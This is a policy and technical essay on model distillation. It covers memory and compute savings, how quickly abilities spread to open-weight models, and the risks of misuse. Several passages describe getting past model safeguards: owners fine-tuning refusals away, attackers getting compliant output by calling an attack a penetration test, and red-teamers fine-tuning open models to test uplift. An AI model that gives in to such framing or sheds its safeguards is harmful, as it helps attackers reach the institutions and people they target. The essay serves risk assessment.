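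A smaller *α* takes less compute but leaves more of the hidden ability in the student. So does suppressing the ability poorly in the teacher. One suppression method left the arithmetic teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for a better method, and the student of the less suppressed teacher relearned them faster. Even the most resistant student can learn the skill again from enough examples, as any new model could.

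The results were more mixed on a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied the damage-and-repair method to Gemma 2 2B and tested it on WMDP, a benchmark that uses questions about biology and cybersecurity as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The model became more resistant to relearning, but its score on general exam questions was 4.88% lower on average, and rival methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they used too little data to repair the model, only 0.015% of the amount in its original pretraining corpus.

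## How distillation cuts cost and spreads capability

Developers make student models because they are cheaper than their teachers, even though the students lose some of their teachers' abilities. But distillation doesn't equally reduce the memory needed to store a model, the arithmetic needed to run it and the computation needed to train it.

### What a smaller copy saves

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and its best student has 32 billion, but the student saves much more memory than computation. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its parameters sit in separate blocks called experts, and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. R1 uses only 37 billion parameters to compute a token, but the computer has to keep all 671 billion in memory because the next token may need different experts. The student uses all 32 billion of its parameters for every token,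 only slightly fewer than R1 uses.

Memory also depends on how precisely the computer stores each parameter. At 8 bits, a parameter takes one byte. Many users reduce the precision to about 4 bits, which loses some accuracy. This reduction is called quantisation, and Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, assumes that it brings the average to 0.54 bytes per parameter.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | 32B student | Ratio |
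|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for parameters at 8 bits | 671 GB | 32 GB | 21 |
| Memory for parameters at 4 bits | 362 GB | 17 GB | 21 |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 32 billion | 1.2 |
| Arithmetic per token | 74 billion FLOP | 64 billion FLOP | 1.2 |

The student needs 95% less memory than R1 but only 14% less arithmetic. The fiftyfold saving in the first section's example assumed a teacher that, unlike R1, used all its parameters for every token. To save much more arithmetic, a developer has to accept a smaller, weaker student. The 7-billion-parameter student needs about 14 billion FLOP per token, a fifth of what R1 needs.

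The memory saving decides what hardware each model needs. An H100, a common data-centre processor, holds 80 GB, so R1's parameters alone fill at least nine of them at 8 bits or five at 4 bits. For a gaming card, Epoch AI adds up three items:

memory = parameters + cache + overhead

The cache holds intermediate results for the text so far. Epoch AI allows 6.6 GiB for it at a length of about 8,000 tokens, and 2 GiB for overhead (1 GiB is about 1.07 GB). At 4 bits the student's parameters take 16.1 GiB, for a total of 24.7 GiB. That fits on one RTX 5090, a gaming card with 29.8 GiB that cost under $2,500 in August 2025, but not on the older RTX 4090, which has 22.4 GiB. At 8 bits the parameters alone would fill the RTX 5090. Even at 4 bits, a reasoning trace of 20,000 tokens increases the cache to about 15 GiB, which pushes the total past the RTX 5090's limit unless the user also compresses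 the cache.

A company that serves thousands of people from the same machines can spread the cost of R1's memory across all of them, so the student's smaller size saves the company less per answer. A person at home needs enough memory for the whole model even to ask one question. The student therefore widens access more than it lowers the price per token.

Once R1 and the base models had been trained, distillation took very little compute. One pass of the 14-billion-parameter student through R1's 4.3 billion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and DeepSeek made two or three passes, for a total of roughly 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training the student's base model, Qwen2.5-14B, took 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over a thousand times as much.

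### Who reaches an ability first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modelled what happens as training gets cheaper in general. In their model, a developer's money buys computation, and computation buys performance:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the money spent on training, *f*ₕ converts it into arithmetic at current hardware prices, *f*ₐ converts the arithmetic into performance with current methods, and *p* is the resulting performance. As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it (the *access effect*), and a given sum buys more performance (the *performance effect*). Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data rather than money.

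Suppose an ability costs $600 million to train today. Epoch AI estimates that reaching the same capability takes about six times less training compute each year. If hardware prices stay put, the cost falls like this:

| Years from now | Cost of the ability | Who could afford it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $600 million | A leading lab |
| 1 | $100 million | A large company |
| 3 | $2.8 million | A well-funded university group |
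| 5 | $77,000 | A few enthusiasts |

The leading lab also gains, because after one year its $600 million buys a model that would have cost $3.6 billion at the start. If efficiency improves *g*-fold each year, a developer with 1/*r* of the leader's budget reaches the leader's level of ability log *r* / log *g* years after the leader does. With a tenth of the budget and *g* = 6, the delay is about 15 months.

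Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to arrive in the same order, with the biggest spenders reaching most of them first and smaller developers following as costs fall. The time in between gives governments and defenders a chance to prepare. But a specialised model could have a dangerous biological ability without a big budget. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A developer may also fail to notice what its model can do until the public is using it.

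In the simple version of the model, everyone's budget stays constant, everyone has the same methods, and people use only AI models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and kept their best methods private, which lengthens their lead. Published weights, paid access and theft let everyone else get the same capabilities sooner.

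Distillation fits only half of this model. A better chip or training method helps at every level of performance, including above the current frontier. Distillation into a small student needs a teacher that already has the ability, so its access effect is strong but its direct performance effect is weak. The nearest case in Pilz and colleagues' paper is a performance ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, where leaders can hardly improve and everyone else catches up. The best available teacher sets a similar ceiling for students, although some students have beaten their teachers on individual tests. This ceiling rises whenever somebody releases a better teacher. An ability that spreads by distillation has therefore nearly always appeared in a larger model first, though that model's developer may not have noticed it.

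### How long the wait is now

Before people can run an AI capability at home, it has to reach an open-weight model and then one small enough for ordinary hardware. Researchers have measured how long the first step takes more often than the second.

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. Epoch AI had put the average at three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The four-month estimate favors open models because it counts one as having caught up unless the closed model's lead is statistically significant. If the open model must have the higher score, the gap is six months. Closed labs also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so public indexes can't include them.

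The measured lag of open models is longer on tests that developers cannot practise on. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reports a lag of about seven months on a furniture-assembly test in September 2026 and six to seven months on cyber skills in October.

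The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' cyber abilities in mid-2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, matched closed models four months older on short tasks and one nearly seven months older on long simulated attacks. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it had fewer of them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two findings are consistent because closed models improved a great deal in those few months.

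There is some evidence that open models are catching up in practical work as well as on tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they consider the newer GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run at home on one gaming card trailed the frontier by about 7 months on two science and knowledge tests and by about 12 months in users' ratings. It warned that small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

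Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article, gives a newer indication but doesn't measure the lag. The best open-weight model that fits on a laptop with 128 GB of memory scored 10 on one composite index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. Qwen3.6 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, scored 46 and takes up only 15 GB at 4 bits, so by Epoch AI's method it would just about fit on an RTX 4090. These scores are for the full-precision versions, and by the article's estimate a typical 4-bit copy would lose one to three points.

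Most of these waits are much shorter than the 15 months that the formula gives for a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget, roughly the position of several Chinese open-weight labs. This would make sense if the compute needed to catch up falls faster than the formula assumes. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far. It finds that the compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year, which would shorten the wait to between 7 and 10 months. Distillation could account for part of this fall, because a student's training total usually leaves out the compute used to train its teacher.

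### How fast the price of a fixed ability falls

Falling prices per token don't measure this well, since a cheap token may come from a model that writes ten times as many of them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore multiplied token prices by the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark. They fitted this equation to data from April 2024 to November 2025:

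log(price) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · logit(score) + *β*₂ · *t*

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further points are harder to gain. *β*₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price at a constant score, so e^(−*β*₂) is the factor by which the price falls each year. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, prices fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year on science questions and competition mathematics. The estimate for programming was similar but used only 21 data points. Among all models, including those that were poor value, prices fell about half as fast.

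Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives roughly the same range, with an example from a very hard mathematics test. Scoring about 27% took 43 million tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, the total cost fell about threefold, or fivefold at a yearly rate. Epoch AI's 2025 estimates ranged much more widely, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the task. Gundlach and colleagues say their own figures are lower because they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, left out the first years of the market and included far more models.

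Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, but show no clear decline for flagship models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest frontier models on a benchmark rises by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because those models are larger and reason for longer. Users can therefore get last year's ability for much less, but using the best models costs more than ever.

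The price gap between individual models varies widely. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is open-weight. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, the figures were $15.17 and $6.12. These are advertised prices, which include each company's chosen profit margin.

### How much of this is due to distillation

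No one appears to have measured distillation's share of the price decline directly, though Gundlach and colleagues come closest. They estimated the effect of competition by comparing closed models with open-weight ones, which carry little markup because any company can host them. They divided the open-weight price trend by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining factor of about three a year to better algorithms in a broad sense. That factor includes distillation, better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and other improvements, so distillation's direct contribution is probably below threefold a year. Cheap distilled models may also have forced competitors to cut their prices.

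Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a rougher estimate, based on evidence it calls patchy. Results from the R1 students suggest that distillation reduces the pretraining compute needed for graduate-level science questions several-fold, and for mathematics by orders of magnitude. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but other improvements also contributed. Epoch AI guesses that the saving is several-fold for a model with broad abilities, and would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities.

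The figure may also overstate what distilled models can do, because they do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. Toner (2026) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that public information does not show how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, and that distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up.

Going from R1 to its quantised student cuts memory from 671 GB to 17 GB, a 39-fold reduction. Distillation into a smaller model accounts for a factor of 21, and quantisation for a little under 2. It is harder to tell how much distillation contributed to the laptop results. The Hugging Face article credits mixture-of-experts designs, quantisation and better training of small reasoning models, and does not mention distillation, although a teacher's traces may well have been part of that training.

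The uncertainty matters for the claim that a ban would deprive people of cheap models. If the price of an ability falls sevenfold a year, it takes 2.4 years to fall a hundredfold. Without distillation, the same fall would take 3.3 years if distillation had supplied a factor of 1.7 a year, and 5.4 years if it had supplied the whole factor of three. Both figures assume that developers find no substitute for distillation, though they would certainly look for one.

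## Whether cheap copies are a danger in themselves

A lower price helps everyone who wants to use a model, including people who want to break into a bank. ControlAI's Miotti could therefore object to a distilled copy even if it left the frontier exactly where it was. An ability does more harm when more people have it and fewer safeguards limit its use, and a cheap copy can change both. As a rough formula,

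expected harm = *n* · *a* · (1 − *b*) · *s* · *d*

where *n* is the number of people with access, *a* is the share of them who attempt something seriously harmful, *b* is the share of attempts that safeguards block, *s* is the chance that an unblocked attempt succeeds, and *d* is the damage from one success. Frontier growth mostly raises *s* and *d*. A small copy that anyone can download raises *n* and brings *b* close to zero, because its owner can train away the refusals and no company monitors the requests.

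Suppose a company serves a million users, one in 100,000 of them attempts something serious, and its filters and account checks block 95% of attempts. Of the ten attempts, an average of 0.5 get through. If ten million similar people download a copy with the same ability and no such protections, all 100 attempts get through, 200 times as many. If the company later finds that it underestimated the model's dangers, it can tighten the filters on its own servers or switch the model off, but it can't recall the downloaded copies.

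Some harms are catastrophic even if they happen only once. If each holder of a copy has the same independent chance *p* of causing such a harm, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* for *n* holders. With *p* at one in ten million, the risk is 0.01% with a thousand holders and 63% with ten million. Real holders are not equally likely to cause harm. The people most determined to do so may have found another way before the copy appears, in which case later holders add less risk than the formula implies.

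How much of the objection applies to a particular student depends on who can get the parameters:

| Teacher | Student | What the copy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | The price falls, but the company can keep its filters and logs |
| Closed | Open-weight | The ability leaves the company's control for good |
| Open-weight | Open-weight | The ability needs less hardware, but users could already remove the safeguards |

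Gemini 1.5 Flash belongs in the first row and the DeepSeek-R1 students in the last. The objection is strongest against an open-weight copy of a closed teacher. Even then, the objection is mostly to releasing weights, which a developer can do with or without distillation.

### Cyberattacks with cheap open models

The attacks of autumn 2026 provide a real test. Many of them used ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a group of AI agents finds targets, tries attacks and collects data. ARTEX does not include a model, so the user connects one, either a closed model such as Claude or an open-weight one such as DeepSeek.

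The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), dated 13 November, describes malicious use since at least August. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in less than three hours. One campaign took personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another compromised customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service. According to the alert, this gave access to the accounts of more than 2,250 other organisations, but the version in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, mentions only attempted sign-ins.

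Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' installations, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributes this to their balance of capabilities, relatively low cost, and lack of observable guardrails when the user called the job penetration testing. So the attackers generally used a model that was good enough, cheap and compliant rather than the strongest one they could find, which is consistent with the objection.

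ARTEX also shows how hard it is to recall software after release. Its developer withdrew it on 8 October, but modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition stayed in circulation. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) reports about 4,200 exposed installations of such programs on 23 November. ARTEX made up around 70% of the total on most days that week. Some installations may belong to security teams testing their own systems. A model's parameters take up much more space than ARTEX, but people can copy them in the same way.

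On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed their low cost to attack programs "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These resellers provide unauthorised access to models that run on a company's servers. The company's account checks do little against a criminal who buys access through somebody else, so *b* may be well below 95% for closed models too.

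The NCSC did not think the attacks were novel, because the agents exploited known kinds of weakness with tools already familiar to typical attackers. Standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The agents were faster and more thorough than human attackers and cheap to run in large numbers. They were also noisy and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later programs might be stealthier. On this assessment, cheap models have mainly increased the number of attempts, which supports the objection's account of how harm grows. But if basic precautions stop nearly all the attempts, organisations that take them can still manage this amount of diffusion.

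The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a public warning issued on 5 December, treats ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. It describes campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. Despite the title, the warning concerns existing AI models, not the superintelligence that ControlAI wants to prevent.

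Defenders can use the same technology. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in early November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. But his main message was that attackers could now exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on an enormous scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

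The gains are also uneven. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers do. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if an agent fails 99 times, whereas a hospital can't let an agent shut down the wrong system even once. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. Cheap models matter most to small defenders, such as local councils, because unlike large software companies they can't afford the best model.

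### Whether the attackers' models were distilled

DeepSeek's Flash models did go through distillation, though apparently not the kind that the exemption is meant to protect. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion, and a final stage of training in two steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned a base model into separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming and agent work, and improved each with reinforcement learning.
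2. They combined more than ten of these specialists into a single student by on-policy distillation.

The loss is the reverse KL from the section on reasoning traces, added up over the teachers:

*L* = Σᵢ *wᵢ* · *D*(*q* ‖ *pᵢ*)

Here *q* stands for the student's probabilities, *pᵢ* for those of specialist *i*, and *wᵢ* for that specialist's weight. A student trained this way could combine the strengths of all its teachers, like the student with two teachers in the first section.

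V4-Flash had its own pretraining run on 32 trillion tokens, so it doesn't look like a compressed copy of V4-Pro. It is cheap to run largely because its design uses only 13 billion of its parameters for each token and, on very long texts, needs a tenth of the arithmetic per token that DeepSeek's previous model did. The later *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that also went through on-policy distillation at the end of training. Its developers credit essentially all the gains from that final phase to better training tasks and environments, and none to new training methods.

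A ban limited to compression distillation would therefore probably have left the attackers with similar models. A ban on all training with another model's outputs would have affected the last step, but DeepSeek could have gone back to the mixed reinforcement learning it replaced. This conclusion would change if much of the Flash models' ability came from outputs of other companies' models, which is a separate question.

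These attacks are evidence about inexpensive open-weight models with weak safeguards, and only indirectly about small distilled ones. They also don't show what happens when people run dangerous models at home. V4-Flash's 284 billion parameters take up 142 GB even at half a byte each, more than four times what an RTX 5090 holds, so attackers who used it presumably rented hardware or paid a hosting company.

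### Added risk and biological weapons

A new copy does extra harm only if it lets people do something that they couldn't do as easily without it:

added risk = harm with the copy − harm without it

The second term includes the harm people could do with every other available model, and with search engines and textbooks. If an equally able and equally cheap open-weight model already exists, another one adds almost no harm. By this measure, most students of open-weight teachers look fairly harmless, except insofar as they reach people who couldn't run or rent the teacher.

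Thinking Machines Lab used this kind of comparison before it released Inkling, an open-weight model. Clark describes the tests in *Import AI 468*. The company ran its own evaluations and hired four outside organisations, one of which, FAR.AI, tested the model on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, as a malicious user might, and tested those. The compliant versions gave no new uplift on weapons or cyber tasks and were comparable to existing open-weight models.

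The fine-tuning makes this a much better test than counting refusals, since anyone with the parameters can remove refusals. But the test only measures risk relative to existing open-weight models. If those models already help people make weapons, Inkling could help them just as much and still pass. And if each of ten releases raised the risk by 5%, none would look alarming on its own, but together they would raise it by 63%. The added-risk test is therefore better suited to judging one student than to deciding whether to exempt all students permanently.

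The absolute level of capability matters most in biology, because one successful attack could kill many people. In 2025, OpenAI warned in its safety report on Deep Research, a closed system, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Open-weight models now trail closed ones by months on most general tests, so they have had time to reach a general level similar to Deep Research's. But those tests measure biological skill poorly or not at all, and Inkling's result doesn't show whether open-weight models as a group have become useful to a novice.

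Small models may be less helpful in biology than their reasoning scores suggest, because they store fewer facts. Before its final training, V4-Flash answered 30.1% of questions on a short-answer factual test, compared with 55.2% for V4-Pro. The gap in competition mathematics was much narrower, at 57.4% against 64.5%. The best R1 student also trailed its teacher by more in science than in mathematics. A user can partly make up for missing facts by giving the model a search engine.

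A biological attack also requires materials and laboratory work. An agent attacking a computer often learns within seconds whether an attempt worked, and can try again at once. Somebody growing a pathogen has to wait for each result and may not know why an attempt failed. A small model is therefore probably less likely to lead to a successful biological attack than to a successful cyberattack, though the biological attack could do far more damage.

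Developers can also try to leave the dangerous knowledge out. Lee and colleagues' suppression and distillation method made such knowledge harder to relearn but somewhat reduced the model's general ability. Thinking Machines Lab is studying whether it can filter the knowledge out of pretraining data. If either approach works well enough, a distilled copy could be safer than its teacher.

### Using the time before an ability spreads

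Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists cause catastrophes, but disputes that governments can prevent this by restricting access indefinitely. Toner distinguishes *frontier targets*, which concern the most advanced systems at a given time, from *fixed-capability targets*, which concern a particular ability such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. Frontier systems need huge computing clusters, which governments can monitor. But a fixed ability keeps getting cheaper, so a government trying to contain it has to monitor more and more people while becoming less effective.

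Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that even real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, and argues that they were enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. A downloaded model has no comparable bottleneck, though biological weapons have some, such as the supply of made-to-order DNA.

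Toner would instead use the *adaptation buffer*, the essay's term for the period between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and when it becomes widely available. In that time, governments could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, prepare vaccines, get defensive tools built with the best models, and help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case for reducing the harm from a given level of diffusion, since diffusion gets harder to control as the number of developers grows.

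The buffer may be too short. The AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills. If a water company needs a year to replace its old control systems, it has to start five to eight months before any closed model demonstrates the ability. Toner therefore wants better forecasts of dangerous abilities, and also supports delaying the release of open versions. Toner concedes that very fast progress could overwhelm this strategy, and that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. ARTEX resembles such a technique. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, describes experts' alarm that the tool can turn any large language model into a powerful hacking tool.

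Toner's distinction counts against using a ban on AI-trained AI to limit diffusion, because such a ban targets the frontier, while cheap copies spread abilities that already exist. On the earlier price estimates, removing distillation would only delay a hundredfold fall in the price of an ability, by roughly one to three years if developers found no substitute. But Toner thinks delay is worthwhile when people use the time well, so someone who accepts the whole argument could still want a waiting period before developers publish copies with newly dangerous abilities.

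### What restriction would cost

The Institute for Progress, whose pacing plan the first section described, would rather see existing abilities spread than AI research automated, because it considers automation riskier. According to Clark, its 23 proposals would also favour research that makes further automation safer. The institute calls for investment in resilience and faster development of defensive uses, so it doesn't assume that the spread of abilities is harmless. Its preference for spread over automation supports exempting copies, as long as they don't themselves speed up automated research.

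Restricting small models could also concentrate power. If only a few companies offered access to capable AI, they could read users' requests, set the price and close accounts, and a government could pressure all those companies at once. Clark expects access to open-weight models to determine how much liberty individuals have with respect to AI, but also acknowledges the risks of misuse. Toner worries about the surveillance that lasting restrictions would require.

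This reply supports open-weight models in general more than distilled ones, because developers can also train small models from scratch. But a ban on distillation would hurt small developers most, because university groups often can't afford the extra data and computation that a leading lab could use to make a cheap model without a teacher. The reply also applies only to ordinary abilities. Few people would argue that freedom requires everyone to have private access to instructions for making a pathogen.

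The diffusion objection is very weak for most uses of small models. Wider access to translation, summaries or replies to customers' letters does little damage even without monitoring, and many open-weight models can already do these jobs. The objection is strongest for an ability that could cause a catastrophe in one use, takes years to defend against, and so far exists only in closed models. Help with biological weapons could meet all three conditions, and a developer that published a distilled model with such an ability could not undo the mistake.

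Cyberattacks fall in between. Cheap open models have already made them more frequent, but most of the weaknesses they exploit have known fixes, and defenders can recover from many successful attacks. The case for restricting copies would be stronger if attack programs became harder to detect, or if cheap models began finding new weaknesses faster than defenders could repair them. Frontier models may reach that point first, in which case restricting copies would only affect how soon everyone else caught up. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, from December 2026, attributes the changing risk to frontier progress.

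## Whether distillation speeds up the frontier indirectly

Distillation could speed up the frontier in two indirect ways. A lab can use distilled models, which cost less to run, to do more research on its next large model. A competitor can also use distillation to copy the leading lab's abilities and then overtake that lab. Neither requires a student model to outperform its teacher, so test scores like those of the DeepSeek-R1 students can't rule out either effect.

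### Large teachers and small students at Google

Google uses distillation to make its cheap Flash models. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist and one of the three researchers who named distillation, said in a February 2026 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, that for several generations each new Flash model has been as good as the previous large Pro model or substantially better. Because each new Flash model learned from a larger model that had already reached that level, these gains don't advance the frontier.

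But distillation does give companies another reason to build very large models. A model that is too slow or expensive for most customers can still pay for itself through its students. Jeff Dean said that Google needs a frontier model to get a highly capable smaller one. It is hard to say how much this incentive matters, since labs also want the best possible model for its own sake.

The teacher may be an unreleased model. Interviewers asked Jeff Dean whether Google was holding back Ultra, its largest class of model, to distil from it. He answered that some of Google's models are internal and not necessarily meant for release, and that Google can distil from its Pro models "as well". This suggests that unreleased models serve as teachers, though he didn't name one.

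When a teacher model is unreleased, outsiders can't easily tell whether its student shows capability growth or only transfer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures that Anthropic published in December, lists three models that the company had not released. The newest scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, scored 179.4. The figures don't show that Anthropic distils these models. But if it distilled the newest one into a student that scored 183, the student would beat every released model in the comparison through transfer alone. Someone who knew only the public scores would count the 3.6-point gain as growth. A lab could also describe a real advance as a copy of an unreleased model, and outsiders couldn't check.

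### What cheap students add to a research budget

Suppose a lab has 1,000 hours of computing time for research, and each research job takes 10 hours with its large model, so it can do 100 jobs. With a student that needs a tenth of the computing time, it could do 1,000, but only if the student can handle all of them. If the student can handle 30 of the original 100 jobs, those take 30 hours instead of 300. The lab can use the 270 hours it saves to run 27 more jobs on the large model or 270 more on the student. If it keeps the same mix of jobs, it completes about 137 in total.

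In general, if the student can do a share *f* of the jobs at 1/*k* of the cost, and the mix stays the same, the lab's output rises by a factor of

*G* = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

Even a student that cost nothing to run would only raise output by 1/(1 − *f*), which is 1.43 when *f* is 30%.

More completed jobs don't bring progress in proportion. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

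speed of software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here means the people and AI systems that come up with ideas and write code, and compute runs the tests of those ideas. If a tenfold cheaper student has the same effect as extra research compute, progress speeds up by a factor of *G*^0.45:

| Share of research jobs the student can do | Jobs completed | Speed of progress |
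|---|---|---|
| 10% | × 1.10 | × 1.04 |
| 30% | × 1.37 | × 1.15 |
| 50% | × 1.82 | × 1.31 |
| 100% | × 10 | × 2.82 |

A student model that writes code adds to labour instead, which would make the figure in the second row 1.19. The exponents come from one way of modelling research, so the table is more useful for seeing how quickly the gain shrinks than for predicting its size.

Distillation also accounts for only part of the gain. If the lab could have made a model that cost a third as much as the large one without using a teacher, it would have completed 125 jobs instead of 137. By the same formula, distillation would add only about 4% to the speed of progress.

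The important unknown is *f*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives some idea of where research compute goes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response to OpenAI's proposal for pacing AI development. Algorithmic progress has dominated recent capability growth, and most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan nevertheless considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

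A student can take over parts of that work, such as writing routine training examples or grading another model's answers. But it can't do a large model's reinforcement learning practice, because the large model has to learn from its own attempts. Nor can it replace experiments in which researchers train new models from scratch. The tenfold saving therefore applies to only part of the research budget. However, *f* should rise with each generation if new students keep matching the previous generation's large models.

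Experiments on small models can also miss algorithms that help much more at large scale. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that finding better algorithms takes compute, and that some innovations need large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a mixture-of-experts design that reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A lab that tested the design only on small models might drop it. Davidson thinks such cases slow automated research only slightly, given how companies probably measure their progress.

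A little evidence suggests that researchers care more about a model's ability than its price. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents. Spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, with most of the increase after late July. Willison's best guess is that employees had just got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, they used AI far more because a better model arrived, and a cheaper copy of the old one would not have had the same effect.

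### Computing power freed from customers

A lab also needs fewer processors to serve its customers when it uses distilled models. This doesn't directly make the next large model cheaper to train, but the lab can use the freed processors for research.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Romeo Dean, 2026) describes a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. If student models served all those customers with a tenth of the compute, the company could move another 17% of its total compute into research. This would increase its research compute by 27% and, by Tadepalli's formula, make progress about 11% faster.

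This is close to an upper limit for that company. Some customers need the large model, and Jeff Dean has noticed that people give models harder tasks as the models improve, so new demand could use up the savings. The 19% is an illustration rather than any company's real figure.

Larsen and Dean want companies to move compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work. They estimate that a 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Under such a cap, an exemption for distillation would be less risky, because a company couldn't use the processors freed by distillation for capabilities research. Distilled models would still let the company do more with the research compute it was allowed, because they need less compute to run.

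Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a different way to slow progress, which is to pause for some days between finishing a new frontier model and using it for capabilities research. The pause would work only if it also covered models distilled from the new one. Otherwise a lab could distil the new model and use the copy for that research during the pause.

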